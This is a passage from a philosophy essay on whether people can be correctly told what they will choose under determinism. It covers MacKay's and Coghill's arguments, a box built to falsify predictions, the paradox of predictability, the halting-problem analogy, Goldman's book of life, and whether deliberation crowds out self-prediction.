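Coghill applies accidental necessity to anything that has occurred, whether or not anyone has observed it. It therefore applies to C in the informed world, so the argument can't be defended on the grounds that nobody has observed C there, while Anna has observed B in the silent world. Anna could also observe C by taking a second reading after telling the man and keeping that one to herself.

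Accidental necessity also undermines the original charge against MacKay. If □ means the same in line 3 as in line 1, the step from "B has occurred" to □B is itself a modal fallacy, since no contingent statement ever becomes necessary, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If □ in line 3 instead means "nobody can now do anything about it", the step is reasonable and resembles van Inwagen's premise about the past. But MacKay could also have called the porridge inevitable for Anna in that sense without committing a fallacy.

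The rest of the reconstruction is sound if we are careful about time. Anna has to read the man's brain before she can tell him what she found, so he is in B when she reads it in both worlds. If B alone guaranteed porridge, he would have porridge in both. So line 1 must mean that if he is in B *and Anna then says nothing*, he has porridge. This conditional, which is very close to the one Watkins offered MacKay in 1971, stays true in both worlds, and telling the man makes its antecedent false. The same point explains Coghill's remark that "You are in state B" is false once Anna has said it to the man, while "I have observed you to be in state B" is still true.

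Coghill's version is clearer on one point than MacKay's distinction between "valid" and "true". Coghill says that the forecast is true at one world and may not be true at another, but within each world it has the same truth value for everybody.

Coghill applies the reconstruction to Peter's denial of Jesus, treating the moment of the prediction and the moment of the denial as two different worlds. He argues that Peter had forgotten the prediction by the time of the denial, since Luke's Gospel says that he remembered it afterwards. Forgetting is a good explanation of why hearing the prediction did not change what Peter did. But two moments in one history are not two possible worlds. Peter heard the prediction and fulfilled it in the same world, so he was told a prediction that came true.

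### If Anna had told him

Ordinary conditionals about what would happen already capture the difference that telling makes. In theories published in 1968 and 1973, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis proposed, roughly, that "if P had happened, Q would have happened" is true if Q happens in the worlds most like ours in which P happens. So the truth of "If Anna said nothing, he would have porridge" depends on the worlds most like ours in which she is silent, while the truth of "If Anna told him, he would have porridge" depends on the worlds most like ours in which she tells him. These are different worlds, like those in the columns of the response table, so the first conditional can be true whether or not the second is.

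A true conditional of this kind can also become false when we add a condition to its "if" clause. "If he came down to breakfast, he would have porridge" may be true because Anna keeps quiet in the nearest worlds in which he comes down. But "If he came down to breakfast and Anna told him he would have porridge, he would have porridge" may be false.

A necessary conditional, by contrast, stays true when a condition is added to its "if" clause. If the man has porridge in every world in which he is in B, he also has it in every world in which he is in B and believes that he is. But MacKay argued that this combination never occurs. If MacKay is right, the longer conditional is true only because its "if" clause is never satisfied, and it is equally true that if the man is in B and believes it, he has prunes. Neither conditional helps him choose his breakfast.

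Perhaps the man would have had prunes if Anna had spoken. That would make his choice sensitive to what he hears, but it wouldn't follow that he could have had prunes while she kept quiet. Some philosophers make a similar inference when they take "she could have done otherwise" to mean "she would have done otherwise if she had tried". List objects that the second statement might be true of someone with an obsession so deep that she could never try.

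### Open for all he knows

Fink thinks a choice is open because the person making it does not yet know what they will decide. If they did know, he says, we would look for the moment of decision in the past. Like MacKay, he sets aside physical chance in the brain. He also thinks an outside observer's ignorance is irrelevant, because a decision doesn't become less free when somebody improves a forecast of it.

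We can model this view with two worlds. In world *u* the man has porridge, and in world *v* he has prunes. The actual world is *u*, but he cannot tell which world he is in. "Possible" now means "true in some world that he cannot rule out", and "he knows that P" means that P is true in every such world. Both breakfasts are then possible for him, even though determinism holds and Anna knows that he will have porridge.

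On this reading, both breakfasts are possible in the silent world, where Coghill says that porridge is inevitable. If Anna tells the man "porridge", and he trusts her and she is right, he can rule out *v*. Only one breakfast is then possible for him, but Coghill claims in line 6 that both are. So the knowledge reading cannot justify line 6, since it has telling remove a possibility, whereas in Coghill's reconstruction telling adds one.

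The same model shows how a true statement can become false just because somebody hears it. Suppose Anna tells the man, "You will have porridge, and you do not know it." This is true in *u*, where he has porridge but cannot rule out *v*, and false in *v*, where he has prunes. In *dynamic epistemic logic*, which studies how information changes what people know, we model a truthful public announcement by removing every world in which it was false just before the speaker made it, so we remove *v*. The man now knows that he will have porridge, so Anna's statement is no longer true. He has still learned that it *was* true when she began to speak.

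MacKay's state specification works in much the same way, because "You are in state B" implies "and you do not believe it," while "You will have porridge" has no such implication. In basic dynamic epistemic logic, a plain statement of fact stays true after a truthful announcement, because announcements change only what people know.

Hearing a prediction can change what the hearer does. The café customer hears "You'll have the soup" and then orders salad. If we represent the waiter's statement by removing the salad world from her model, only the soup world remains, even though she orders salad. To describe her correctly, we need a model in which the waiter's words can change her order as well as her beliefs. Logicians have developed such models, but they have to include what she would do after each thing the waiter might say, which the response table already records.

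Fink also suggests that someone who receives a correct prediction before deciding could put it aside for a while and go back to weighing the options, because knowing something is not the same as having it in mind. Fink admits that this would be "a little schizophrenic". The suggestion also abandons the two-world model, since a man who knows he will have porridge has already ruled out prunes, even while he is thinking about something else.

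### Possible for the agent

List offers a third way for both breakfasts to be possible. He argues that physics describes the world in far more detail than we use when we ask what a person can do, and that for this question we should use our best theory of human action. That theory describes people by things like their beliefs, aims and surroundings. List calls a state at this level an *agential state*. Many different physical states can correspond to the same agential state, but no physical state corresponds to more than one.

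Suppose the man is at the table, hungry and undecided. His brain could be in either of two physical states that match this description, *m*₁ and *m*₂. By physical law, *m*₁ leads to porridge and *m*₂ to prunes. Neither physical history branches, so physical determinism holds. But the two histories are identical in beliefs, aims and surroundings until he chooses. If we describe them only in those terms and apply List's definition of accessibility, each is accessible from the other before he chooses, so "possibly porridge" and "possibly prunes" are both true at the agential level.

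Coghill objects that *m*₁ and *m*₂ exclude each other. If the man's brain is actually in *m*₁, he will have porridge, and he could have prunes only by departing from the physically determined course. Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, present a version of this objection that Gebharter had published in 2020. In their example, three physical states are compatible with an agent's deciding what to drink, one leading to tea, one to coffee and one to vodka. Whichever state the agent is actually in, it leads to only one drink. They add that even a brilliant neuroscientist who knew every brain state compatible with her desire for tea could not choose which of them she was in.

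List responds to critics who reason from the physical past in this way in *What's wrong with the consequence argument*, where he argues that van Inwagen's argument confuses the physical level with the level of agents. Cyr and Gilley answer that the argument can be stated entirely in terms of physical facts. If nobody has a choice about the physical state of the man's body at breakfast, and that state settles what he is eating, then nobody has a choice about what he is eating. They think List has stopped holding the past or the laws fixed without saying so, and needs to explain why he may.

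Sekatskaya and Gebharter accept this diagnosis and think that List's view can survive it. They hold fixed the laws and the agent's past as a theory of human action would describe it, but let the finer physical details vary. Both breakfasts are then possible because the man might have been in *m*₂. This sense of "possible" is coherent, and probably close to what a friend means by saying that he could have had prunes, but it does not make a different breakfast possible given exactly the same physical past. *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* (2025) makes the general point that the standard argument from determinism excludes only one kind of possibility. Its defenders can accept that there are possible worlds with different pasts or different laws.

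Coghill's objection to List applies equally to Coghill's own informed world. There the man is in C, and states that would have led to the other breakfast are no more available to him than *m*₂ is to a man in *m*₁. List's kind of possibility doesn't restore the contrast between the two worlds either, because it doesn't depend on Anna's telling the man anything. Both breakfasts can be possible in List's sense while she keeps quiet, and both can still be possible after she correctly tells him that he will have porridge, because a description of what he believes and wants may still leave out the physical detail she used.

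Coghill suggests repairing List's account by reversing it, so that one physical state could correspond to several agential states. Physics could then be deterministic while the agent's choices were not. But MacKay's argument assumes that a belief cannot change unless the brain changes too. If one brain state could correspond to several beliefs, the man might come to believe Anna's specification while staying in B, and the specification would still be true.

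## A device built to do the opposite of what is predicted

Anna's prediction might or might not change the man's breakfast, but the builder of a machine can decide whether a prediction affects what the machine does. Suppose that Dorst's box with two lights has a red and a green button on the front, and that one of the lights, red or green, will come on at noon. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (2025), Takács requires anyone predicting the light on a box of this kind to press the button of that colour at 11:59. Inside, a wire runs from the red button to the green light and another from the green button to the red light.

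The box shows green when the prediction is "red" and red when the prediction is "green". No prediction P satisfies *f*(P) = P, so the box has no self-consistent prediction. If red counts as A, the box is agent 3 or agent 7, depending on which light comes on when nobody presses a button.

Determinism does not rule out building such a box. Ismael suggests that anyone who doubts this should ask whether Newton's laws of motion allow a tabletop version, and they obviously do.

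### A predictor that knows everything

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every particle. If the laws of nature are deterministic and this intelligence can do the calculations, it should know the whole future. If it has to press one of the buttons on the box, it ought to be right, because it knows everything that determines which light will come on. But the light will be the other colour, so it will be wrong. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*.

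The story describes no possible course of events, so some part of it must be false. Ismael compares it to the story of a time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather. That story can be consistent if, for example, the gun jams or the traveller slips on a banana peel, but the accident would have to be arranged from the beginning of time. We may accept such accidents in a world with time travel, but it would be very odd if a consistent story about a box on a table required them too.

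Part of the puzzle disappears once we separate working out which light will come on from pressing the matching button. A second observer who knows that the predictor will press red by default can secretly write down "green" and be right. Rummens and Cuypers add that the predictor may know this too, but the knowledge does not help it press the matching button, because whichever button it presses, the other light comes on.

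Two questions remain. Why is an ideal predictor no better off than anyone else in front of the box? And can a predictor inside the world always at least work out the answer privately?

### Popper, Scriven and the race to calculate

Discussion of the limits of prediction in a deterministic world began with the 1950 paper by Karl Popper that MacKay credited. Popper asked what a calculating machine could predict about itself. Rummens and Cuypers find three arguments in the paper. Two are roughly that a machine cannot describe its own activity of describing, and that it cannot hold enough information about itself to predict accurately. The third uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined a computer that had to predict whether it would later be able to answer a question of this sort about the information it would then have.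 Rummens and Cuypers object that an engineer could make the computer respond to every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

Popper's machines are limited in self-knowledge, but they aren't built to defy predictions. Michael Scriven, a philosopher of science, added the motive to defy them. Philosophers were discussing his idea before it was in print. Patrick Suppes read a reply to it at a meeting in Columbus, Ohio, in May 1963 and published the reply as *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964).

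Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes an insurance agent who looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover the car against collisions. The driver infers that the agent expects another accident, drives more carefully and proves the agent wrong, although the agent never stated a prediction. Scriven then considers a chooser who gets no such hint. If the chooser knows what information the predictor has, the chooser can still work out the prediction and do something else.

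Scriven calls a chooser *contrapredictive* if surprising the predictor is worth more to the chooser than the largest difference in value between the options. If soup is worth 10 to the café customer and salad is worth 7, she is contrapredictive if surprising the waiter is worth more than 3. Suppose she is, and that she has all the waiter's information and time to reason from it. If that information implied that she would order soup, the waiter would predict soup, and she would work this out and order salad. Scriven concludes that the information either implies something false or implies nothing about her order.

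Scriven's argument goes further than the box, which falsifies only predictions that somebody enters. A predictor can avoid being proved wrong by the box by keeping the prediction secret, but Scriven's chooser does not need to receive a prediction to falsify it. Scriven writes, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

The argument has two weaknesses. First, Rummens and Cuypers point out that it confuses what the information logically implies with what somebody manages to infer from it. Inferring is a mental event that takes time. If determinism is true and the information is complete, the information implies what the customer will order, whether or not the waiter can infer it.

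The other weakness, which Lewis and Richardson noticed in *Scriven on human unpredictability* (1966), is that Scriven's argument needs both parties to finish their calculations. If the waiter runs out of time, his failure to predict shows nothing of interest. If the customer runs out of time, she can't be sure of avoiding what he predicts. But the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose, for example, that each has to trace the other's whole calculation and then take one more step. If the waiter's calculation takes *w* steps and the customer's takes *c*, then *w* must be at least *c* + 1 and *c* at least *w* + 1, which is impossible. Either could finish if given enough time relative to the other, but not both.

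I. J. Good's 1971 contribution also concerned speed. As Rummens and Cuypers describe it, the predictor makes a secret prediction, the chooser discovers it and changes course, the predictor makes another, and whoever calculates faster wins. Rummens and Cuypers respond by fixing the time of the prediction. If the predictor must commit at 11:59 and the light comes on at noon, the box has a minute to react. A predictor that waited until the box could no longer respond would hardly be predicting.

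So Scriven's version depends on the chooser keeping up with the predictor, which it may fail to do. The box doesn't have this problem, even if the predictor has unlimited time before 11:59 and any amount of computing power. The predictor tells the box its prediction, so the box needs almost no computing power.

### Where does the predictor go wrong?

Rummens and Cuypers attribute the failure to the predictor being *embedded*, meaning part of the world it predicts. Let P be the button pressed and A the light that comes on. The past and the laws fix both P and A, which gives two conditions. An embedded predictor succeeds only if a third condition also holds, P = A, and three conditions on two quantities may be impossible to satisfy. An *external predictor* is outside the universe, and nothing in the universe depends on its prediction, P*, so P* can always be set equal to A.

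Dorst replies that this only restates what needs explaining. It also fails to separate the two observers, since the second, who has the secret note, can be inside the universe too and still meet all three conditions. Being inside the universe makes it possible for a prediction to affect the action it predicts, but the prediction fails because the device is wired to do the opposite.

In a 2019 paper, Ismael looks instead at what the predictor can know. In Newtonian physics, no list of past events, however long, settles what happens next, because a body not on the list might exert a force. The list settles the future only when combined with the statement that it is complete. Ismael argues that an observer inside the world can collect facts forever without being able to establish that the list is complete.

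Special relativity makes the gap easier to see. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can be affected only by things close enough for their light to have reached it. Light travels about 18 million kilometres between 11:59 and noon. Something happening 10 million kilometres away at 11:59 could therefore affect the box by noon, but no information about it could have reached the predictor when it pressed the button. In general, no one who could still use the facts that fix an event to prevent it has access to all of them.

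Dorst objects that the predictor could guess. Suppose it collects a great many facts, stops looking and assumes that there are no more. If that happens to be true, the predictor has everything it needs to calculate which light will come on, although it doesn't *know* that it does. Dorst also describes a small universe made of square cells, with a visible edge, whose inhabitants could check every cell. The box is no easier to predict correctly in either case if it is told the prediction.

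This objection succeeds, and there is an even simpler one. If nothing disturbs the box, the predictor can work out from the wiring diagram alone what each button will do, and neither button is correct. Ignorance of the rest of the universe therefore cannot be why the predictor fails. Ismael's paper also gives a second explanation, which does not depend on ignorance. To work out from the available facts what the light will do, the predictor would first have to predict its own prediction, and each answer would give it a reason to change that answer.

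### Could the laws depend on the prediction?

In *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016), Ismael had proposed a different solution, which Dorst defends against Ismael's later one. It uses a view associated with David Hume, on which laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens, including what has not happened yet, and do not make things happen. Suppose that the predictor has the right past state, applies what it takes to be the laws, and calculates "red". Somebody enters "red" and the green light comes on. That event is part of what the true laws have to summarise, so the predictor must have been mistaken about the laws. Dorst compares this to guessing what tune somebody is playing on a piano when you can only answer by playing a note on the same piano. The note becomes part of the tune and can make the guess wrong.

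The solution has a serious drawback, as Dorst admits. If future events already exist, the summary of them exists too, and the predictor could guess it. Dorst therefore has to suppose that future events are not yet real. This view is hard to reconcile with relativity, and few of Hume's followers have combined it with his view of laws.

The drawback might be acceptable if nothing else explained the failure, and Dorst has an example meant to show that nothing else does. Avi makes an educated guess about the laws and the state of the world at some past time. Her colleague Trey plans to calculate what her guess implies about a two-light box and enter the result into the box. Since the box will make whatever Trey enters false, Dorst thinks that Avi should lose nearly all confidence in her guess, as long as Trey calculates correctly.

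But if Avi's guess is true, Trey cannot both calculate the light's colour correctly and enter the result. The colour her guess implies depends on which colour Trey enters, and Trey is supposed to enter the colour her guess implies. Because the box shows the opposite of whatever Trey enters, a correct answer would have to be "red" exactly when it was "green". No procedure can give such an answer, so the calculation will stall or contain a mistake. The box would show the opposite colour whether Avi's guess was true or false, so this is not evidence against her guess. The explanation works equally well whether the laws govern events or merely summarise them.

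### The likeness to Turing's halting proof

Trey's difficulty resembles a result in the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever. If such a program, H, existed, somebody could write a program D that runs H on D itself and then does the opposite of what H predicts. If H outputs "it stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "it runs forever", D stops. H is wrong about D in either case, so H cannot exist.

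Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that the paradox of predictability has the same source. According to Takács, who follows Gijsbers, the paradox arises even if the predictor reveals nothing and is not part of the universe. If the predictor uses a definite procedure that something in the universe can run, that thing can run the procedure on itself and do the opposite of the result. A disembodied intelligence that uses the procedure fails for the same reason as a physical one. This would undermine Rummens and Cuypers's reliance on an external observer.

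Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, objects that the halting problem is about what a program will *ever* do. We can always predict a program's state after a trillion steps by running it that far, but we may be unable to establish that it will never stop. A prediction about a light at noon concerns a fixed time, so Turing's theorem does not rule it out. Takács reports that Rummens also rejected the comparison, as a mathematical construction with no bearing on physical agents.

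A version of Turing's trick does work with deadlines, though. Suppose that a predictor always answers within an hour. A programmer can write a program that runs a copy of the predictor for an hour, on the question of what this very program will print, and then prints the opposite. The predictor will be wrong about it. Another predictor with two hours to spare can simply run the program and see. For every predictor with a time limit there is some program it gets wrong, but no program defeats every predictor. This is also what Lewis and Richardson's point about timing would lead us to expect. The comparison therefore fits Scriven's chooser, who has to duplicate the predictor's reasoning, much better than it fits the box, which only has to receive a signal. (Programs that search for proofs about their own actions can use the same trick.)

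A predictor that must also predict itself faces an extra obstacle. Syrakos supposes that a computer could predict its own complete state at twice the speed of events, so that after 5 seconds it would have worked out its state at 10 seconds. That state would include a memory holding a prediction for 20 seconds, which would in turn contain one for 40 seconds, and so on. A finite memory would have to contain an endless future, which is impossible unless the computer is idle and nothing changes. This rules out complete self-prediction of that kind even without any box, but it doesn't rule out predicting one fact about oneself, such as which button one will press.

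### Is there anything to explain?

Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joven Joaquin, whose 2021 paper Dorst discusses, think we don't need to look for an explanation. A predictor that is always right cannot give a prediction to a working box that falsifies every prediction it receives, because the description contradicts itself. Similarly, nobody who has seen Turing's proof asks for a further reason why a general halting program is impossible. Dorst agrees that we cannot demand an explanation but thinks we should prefer to have one. For example, when we ask why an unstoppable force cannot meet an immovable object, we learn that forces have sizes and that there is no largest size.

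Syrakos thinks the puzzle depends on mixing mental and physical terms. In the example, a heavy block sits beyond the last domino in a row. If the block is in the near slot, it props up the last domino when the others topple. If it is in the far slot, the last domino falls. The predictor must put the block in the near slot to say "It will fall" and in the far slot to say "It will stand." Described as a request for a prediction, the task sounds like something a clever enough predictor should be able to do. Described physically, the task is to prop up the last domino and have it fall, or to leave it without a prop and have it stand, and nobody would expect knowledge of the physical laws to help with that.

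The meanings of the slots are a convention. If we swap them, so that the near slot means "It will stand", every prediction comes true, although the dominoes, the block and the laws are unchanged. Swapping the labels on the box's buttons has the same effect, and turns it from agent 3 or 7 into agent 2 or 6. Whether a device is contrarian therefore depends on both its wiring and the code for reading its inputs.

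It doesn't follow that the puzzle is only about words. Dzhafarov (2023), in a review of Syrakos's paper, compares the puzzle with the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false." Many people think there is no fact about whether the liar sentence is true, but there is a fact about which light will come on at noon, even if the predictor cannot announce it. Dzhafarov concludes that we can learn something from the case about how determinism relates to predictability. Ismael likewise points out that we can describe the arrangement without the word "prediction", as a chain of causes that carries information about an event to a system designed to prevent it.

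Dzhafarov and Syrakos are both right up to a point. Once we fix the code, the box makes every message in that code incorrect. The response table is enough to explain this result, which does not support the idea that determinism leaves the light unsettled.

### Does the box refute determinism?

Takács draws a much larger conclusion, that the paradox refutes "scientific determinism". This is Popper's term for the doctrine that scientific methods could in principle calculate every event in advance, to any desired precision. Takács says this doctrine is logically much stronger than determinism itself, but also that we should take determinism to be this doctrine.

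If the stronger doctrine requires a predictor inside the world that can correctly announce every event to anyone, the inference succeeds, because the box is a counterexample. If the doctrine requires only that somebody could calculate each event without announcing it, the box is not a counterexample, and Takács has to rely on the argument from Gijsbers. That argument shows at most that each predictor of a certain kind gets some system wrong. Takács sums it up as a proof that no deterministic system can ever be predicted, but it can't prove that, because astronomers do predict eclipses.

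The inference fails completely against determinism in the ordinary sense, the view that the past and the laws fix what happens. The box falsifies every prediction because its wiring fixes the light for each button. If chance played a part in the wiring, the light would sometimes match the button, and some predictions would come true. The box's reliability therefore depends on determinism, so the box cannot refute it. In 1965, Scriven rejected the idea that determinism implies complete predictability but recognized that the argument does not affect determinism understood as the rule of exact laws. We may be able to explain a choice exactly after it happens, even if nobody could have inferred it beforehand.

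### Defiance without a will

Many people feel that their ability to do the opposite of what anyone says they will do shows that they are free. Ismael's 2016 chapter *The Paradox of Predictability* suggests that this ability makes our actions free in a concrete, practical sense that is compatible with deterministic laws.

Scriven proposed an experiment to demonstrate the ability. A predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns it the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said, so the chance that none of ten guesses match is 1 in 1,024. Scriven can therefore almost certainly defy even the prediction that full knowledge would have supported. But the box would pass this test just as well, for any number of rounds.

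Nobody thinks that the box is free, so reliably falsifying the predictions one is told is not enough for freedom. It isn't necessary either. Rummens and Cuypers describe somebody predicting that you will help a neighbour mend a shed tomorrow. Unlike the box, you can act as predicted, and you do, because you see no reason not to. It would be strange to say that you helped less freely because the prediction was correct.

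Rummens and Cuypers therefore propose that what matters is *take-it-or-leave-it control*, the ability to reject a prediction under some conditions and accept it under others. You might accept most predictions but reject one that somebody is using to manipulate you. You might also reject one after learning that a preference you thought was your own came from social pressure. This ability is closer to what we value in people than mere contrariness. But an engineer could add a switch to the box so that it reversed predictions only when the switch was on, and that would not make it free either. The difference between the box and a person must lie in what the conditions are and whether the agent understands them as reasons.

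Syrakos points out that a person who hears a prediction in English and another who hears it in Greek may both defy it, although the sounds have nothing physical in common. Syrakos infers that people respond to meanings, that meanings are not physical causes, and that people therefore have free will. The inference is weak, since a machine with a translation program could also respond to both sentences in the same way. Syrakos concedes that the conclusion comes from a separate argument about meaning and not from the paradox.

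Ismael's later paper has a more promising idea about predictions that cannot fail. If you ask somebody, "What answer are you about to give to this question?", whatever they answer will be true. Ismael thinks deciding is like this. You may not *do* what you decide to do, but you cannot be wrong that you have decided it, so you can base your answer on what you want instead of on the evidence. That is the difference between "I'm going to be sick" and "I'm going to go for a walk." The box with its labels swapped is a better model for this kind of freedom than the original box. Whoever presses "green" on it gets green, and it is more natural to say that they chose the light than that they predicted it.

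## A person who reads a true account of their own future

Unlike the crossed wires in the box, people who set out to defy a prediction sometimes make mistakes. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman gives an example in *Actions, Predictions, and Books of Life* (1968). He imagines finding an old book in a library with his own name as its title. It describes his childhood accurately and reminds him of things he had forgotten.

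Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012) reprints the scene, in which Goldman turns to the entries for that day. According to the book, he finds it on the shelf at 2:36 p.m. and starts to read. At 3:03 he reads the entry for 3:03, which describes him reading it and thinking how remarkable the book is. He decides to prove the book wrong and looks 18 minutes ahead. The entry for 3:21 is "He is reading this sentence." He only has to avoid reading that sentence at 3:21, so he closes the book.

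Then his mind wanders. He wants to relive a memory that the book had brought back, and it seems safe to reread a passage about his past. He loses track of time, and when his attention returns, he thinks the entry was for 3:19. The clock shows 3:21, so he believes he has already won. He opens the book to check, lands on the wrong page, skips ahead and reads "He is reading this sentence" in the entry for 3:21, while the clock still shows 3:21.

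### What the book of life proves

Whoever wrote the book allowed for Goldman's reading it. If the book had stayed in a locked cupboard, he couldn't have read that sentence at 3:21, and the entry would have been false. The entry is a compensated prediction of an action, and it comes true even though the person it describes has read it and is trying to falsify it.

One consistent story is enough to refute the claim that nobody can correctly be told what they are about to do. A defender of MacKay might reply that Goldman read the sentence by accident, whereas MacKay was talking about voluntary acts. But the book could also contain an entry that its reader doesn't want to defy, like the prediction that Coghill would leave out the beans.

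Goldman wanted to show that our world may be deterministic. He imagined a deterministic world that contains predictions of what people do and yet looks very much like ours. This shows that ordinary experience doesn't rule out determinism, but it is hardly evidence for it, since a world with some chance in it could look just as much like ours.

The story depends on Goldman misremembering a time and opening the book at the wrong moment, and one such slip isn't strange. But a more careful reader would leave the book with the librarian until half past three, and the author would then need a different accident. If the book were long and its reader took precautions against every entry, the author would need a great many accidents, as in a world where something always stops the time traveller from killing his grandfather.

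### Is there a book for every reader?

Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011), a supplement to a philosophy textbook, describes a man called Fred Schmidlap who reads a book predicting his actions and perversely puts on socks of a different colour from the one it predicts. No scientist, however good, could write a book that correctly predicts the colour if Fred reads it first, though a prediction kept secret from him could still be right.

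Fred does the opposite of whatever he reads about his choice of socks, so no complete book about his future can be correct if he reads it. Suppose a book has ten entries, each about a choice between two actions, and the reader's response to each entry depends only on that entry. There are four ways of responding to a single entry, and a correct entry is possible for three of them. A correct book is therefore possible for (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6 per cent, of the ways of responding to all ten. This is a share of possible response patterns, not of people. An author who may leave things out has a much easier job, because a book about Fred can be accurate if it never mentions his socks.

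For other readers, more than one book would be correct. Suppose a student can't choose between medicine and law and trusts her book completely. She would study whichever one it predicted, so its author helps to choose her career, much as Kopec's economist could settle the fate of the bank. With ten independent choices of this kind, any of 1,024 different books could be correct. If the author had shares in a law school and wrote "law", the student would still find years later that the book had been correct.

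Some outcomes don't depend on the reader's choices in this way. In a story by Richard Taylor, which Hasker used against MacKay, a man named Osmo reads that he will die in a plane crash, tries to prevent it, and dies in the crash anyway. But the crash is something that happens to Osmo, so the accuracy of that prediction is little evidence about whether he could have read a correct account of what he would choose.

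### Peter and Nineveh

Peter disowned Jesus, as Jesus had foretold, although Peter had insisted that he would sooner die. In *God's Foreknowledge and Prophecy* (2004), Tinker uses MacKay's argument to explain why the prediction came true. Peter didn't believe the prediction, and a person who disbelieves a prediction is left much as if they had never heard it. A forecast that ignored the effect of telling him could therefore still come true.

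This may well be right about Peter. But Tinker also agrees with MacKay that only forecasts of this kind are useful, because nobody is obliged to believe a forecast that has been adjusted for its own effect. Someone who knew Peter well enough to foresee his disbelief could have allowed for it in the forecast, told him the result, and been right. The other disciples would also have been correct to believe that forecast.

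The prophet Jonah had the opposite experience. He announced that Nineveh would be overthrown in forty days, the people fasted and gave up their evil ways, and God spared the city. Nineveh would have fallen if Jonah had stayed at home, and presumably also if he had announced that it was safe, since its people would have carried on as before. On those assumptions, Nineveh was like agent 3, and the only correct thing Jonah could have announced was that the city would fall *unless* its people changed. Tinker points to a passage in Jeremiah in which God attaches that condition to warnings against nations.

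The case of King Hezekiah shows the difference between a warning and a forecast even more clearly. The prophet Isaiah tells him that he will die and will not recover. Hezekiah prays, and God gives him fifteen more years. Tinker favours the theologian Paul Helm's reading, in which God had always intended Hezekiah to recover by asking for recovery, and knew that he would ask only if his death was sincerely announced. On this reading, the announcement achieves its purpose when the death it announces does not happen.

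### Can you decide what you already know you will do?

Goldman tried to refute what he read, and Peter didn't believe the prediction he heard. If someone instead accepts a prediction of their own act, can they still be deciding whether to do it?

Stuart Hampshire and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in "Decision, Intention and Certainty" (*Mind*, 1958) that a person cannot be certain of what they will do while still deciding whether to do it. You can become certain by making up your mind, but then you have finished deciding. You can also become certain from evidence, as an onlooker would, but they thought you would then regard the act as something that will happen to you, like falling asleep after an injection, and so as not up to you.

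The second half of this is too strong. You may be certain, from long experience of yourself, that you won't steal from the friend you are staying with tonight. The decision is still yours, because your certainty rests on knowing that you don't want to steal. The argument also requires certainty. If a man learns that people in his position accept a certain job nine times in ten, he has some evidence about what he will do, but he can go on weighing up the job as before.

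*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes a weak thesis, that people choosing between options can't be certain which they will take, from a strong thesis, that they can't even assign probabilities to the options. Rabinowicz lists Goldman as a supporter of the weak thesis, based on a 1970 book. This is consistent with the library story, because Goldman never decides to read the sentence at 3:21 and is sure that he won't.

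### The argument from betting

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the best-known defenders of the strong thesis, and Levi coined the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Both start from the idea that the bets you would accept reveal your probability for an event. If you think rain is 60 per cent likely, you should be willing to pay up to 6 for a ticket that pays 10 if it rains.

A bet on your own action, by contrast, can give you a reason to change what you do. Suppose the café customer, who values soup at 10 and salad at 7, can bet that she will order salad. If a ticket costs 10 and pays 15, she can buy it, order salad and end up with 7 + 5 = 12, which is better than soup. If a ticket costs 4 and pays 6, the same plan gives her only 7 + 2 = 9, which is worse than soup. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, yet she should buy the first ticket and refuse the second.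 Spohn concluded that she has no betting rate, and so no probability, for what she is about to order.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) argues from a bet on the better option. The customer can buy a ticket that pays 5 if she orders soup. Buying it at price *p* and then ordering soup is worth 15 − *p* to her. This beats all her other options if the price is below 5, and equals ordering soup without the ticket if the price is exactly 5. She would therefore pay up to 5, the full prize. If her probability for soup is the most she would pay divided by the prize, it must be 1, so she is certain that she will order soup.

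Levi adds the weak thesis, that an option you are certain not to take isn't available to you. Salad is then no longer an option for her. The same reasoning applies to anyone who assigns probabilities to their options while choosing, so their only options would be the best ones, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. To avoid this, Levi holds that people should not assign probabilities to their options while deciding. He grants that having such probabilities isn't incoherent, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

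Rabinowicz replied to an earlier version by arguing that wanting to do two things together doesn't mean wanting to do either alone. A motorist behind a slow lorry may want to swerve and accelerate, but won't accelerate if there is any doubt about swerving. Similarly, a customer with any doubt about ordering soup has no reason to pay 5 for a ticket that can never pay more than 5. Levi answers that she can't have any such doubt, because he is offering her the ticket and the soup as a single choice. If she has to consider the ticket on its own, she doesn't control at that moment whether she orders soup, and she isn't deliberating about it.

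That answer preserves the calculation, but the calculation no longer shows how likely she is to order soup. A customer who had thought soup 60 per cent likely and one who had thought it 95 per cent likely would both pay 5 for the ticket, because the ticket gives each of them a new reason to order soup. Rabinowicz concludes that offering the bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure, much as telling someone a prediction can change the action it is about. So the customer may still have a probability for ordering soup even though she has no betting rate for it.

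He also describes an arrangement that would measure it. The customer agrees to a price for a ticket that pays 10 if she orders soup, with no idea whether she will have to buy the ticket or sell it. Buying would give her a reason to order soup and selling a reason not to, so the agreement itself doesn't sway her either way. If she thinks soup is 60 per cent likely and judges by the worse of the two cases, the only price she can accept is 6. At a price of 5, for example, having to sell would cost her 1 on average. Rabinowicz admits that real people would nearly always have some idea whether they would be buying or selling.

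Spohn also argues, more simply, that you choose the act you like best however probable it is, so the probability is no use to you. Rabinowicz replies that you may have worked out the probability yesterday on good evidence, and that starting to deliberate gives you no reason to discard it. It can also save time, because you needn't think hard about an unattractive option that you are very unlikely to take.

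### Agents and bookmakers

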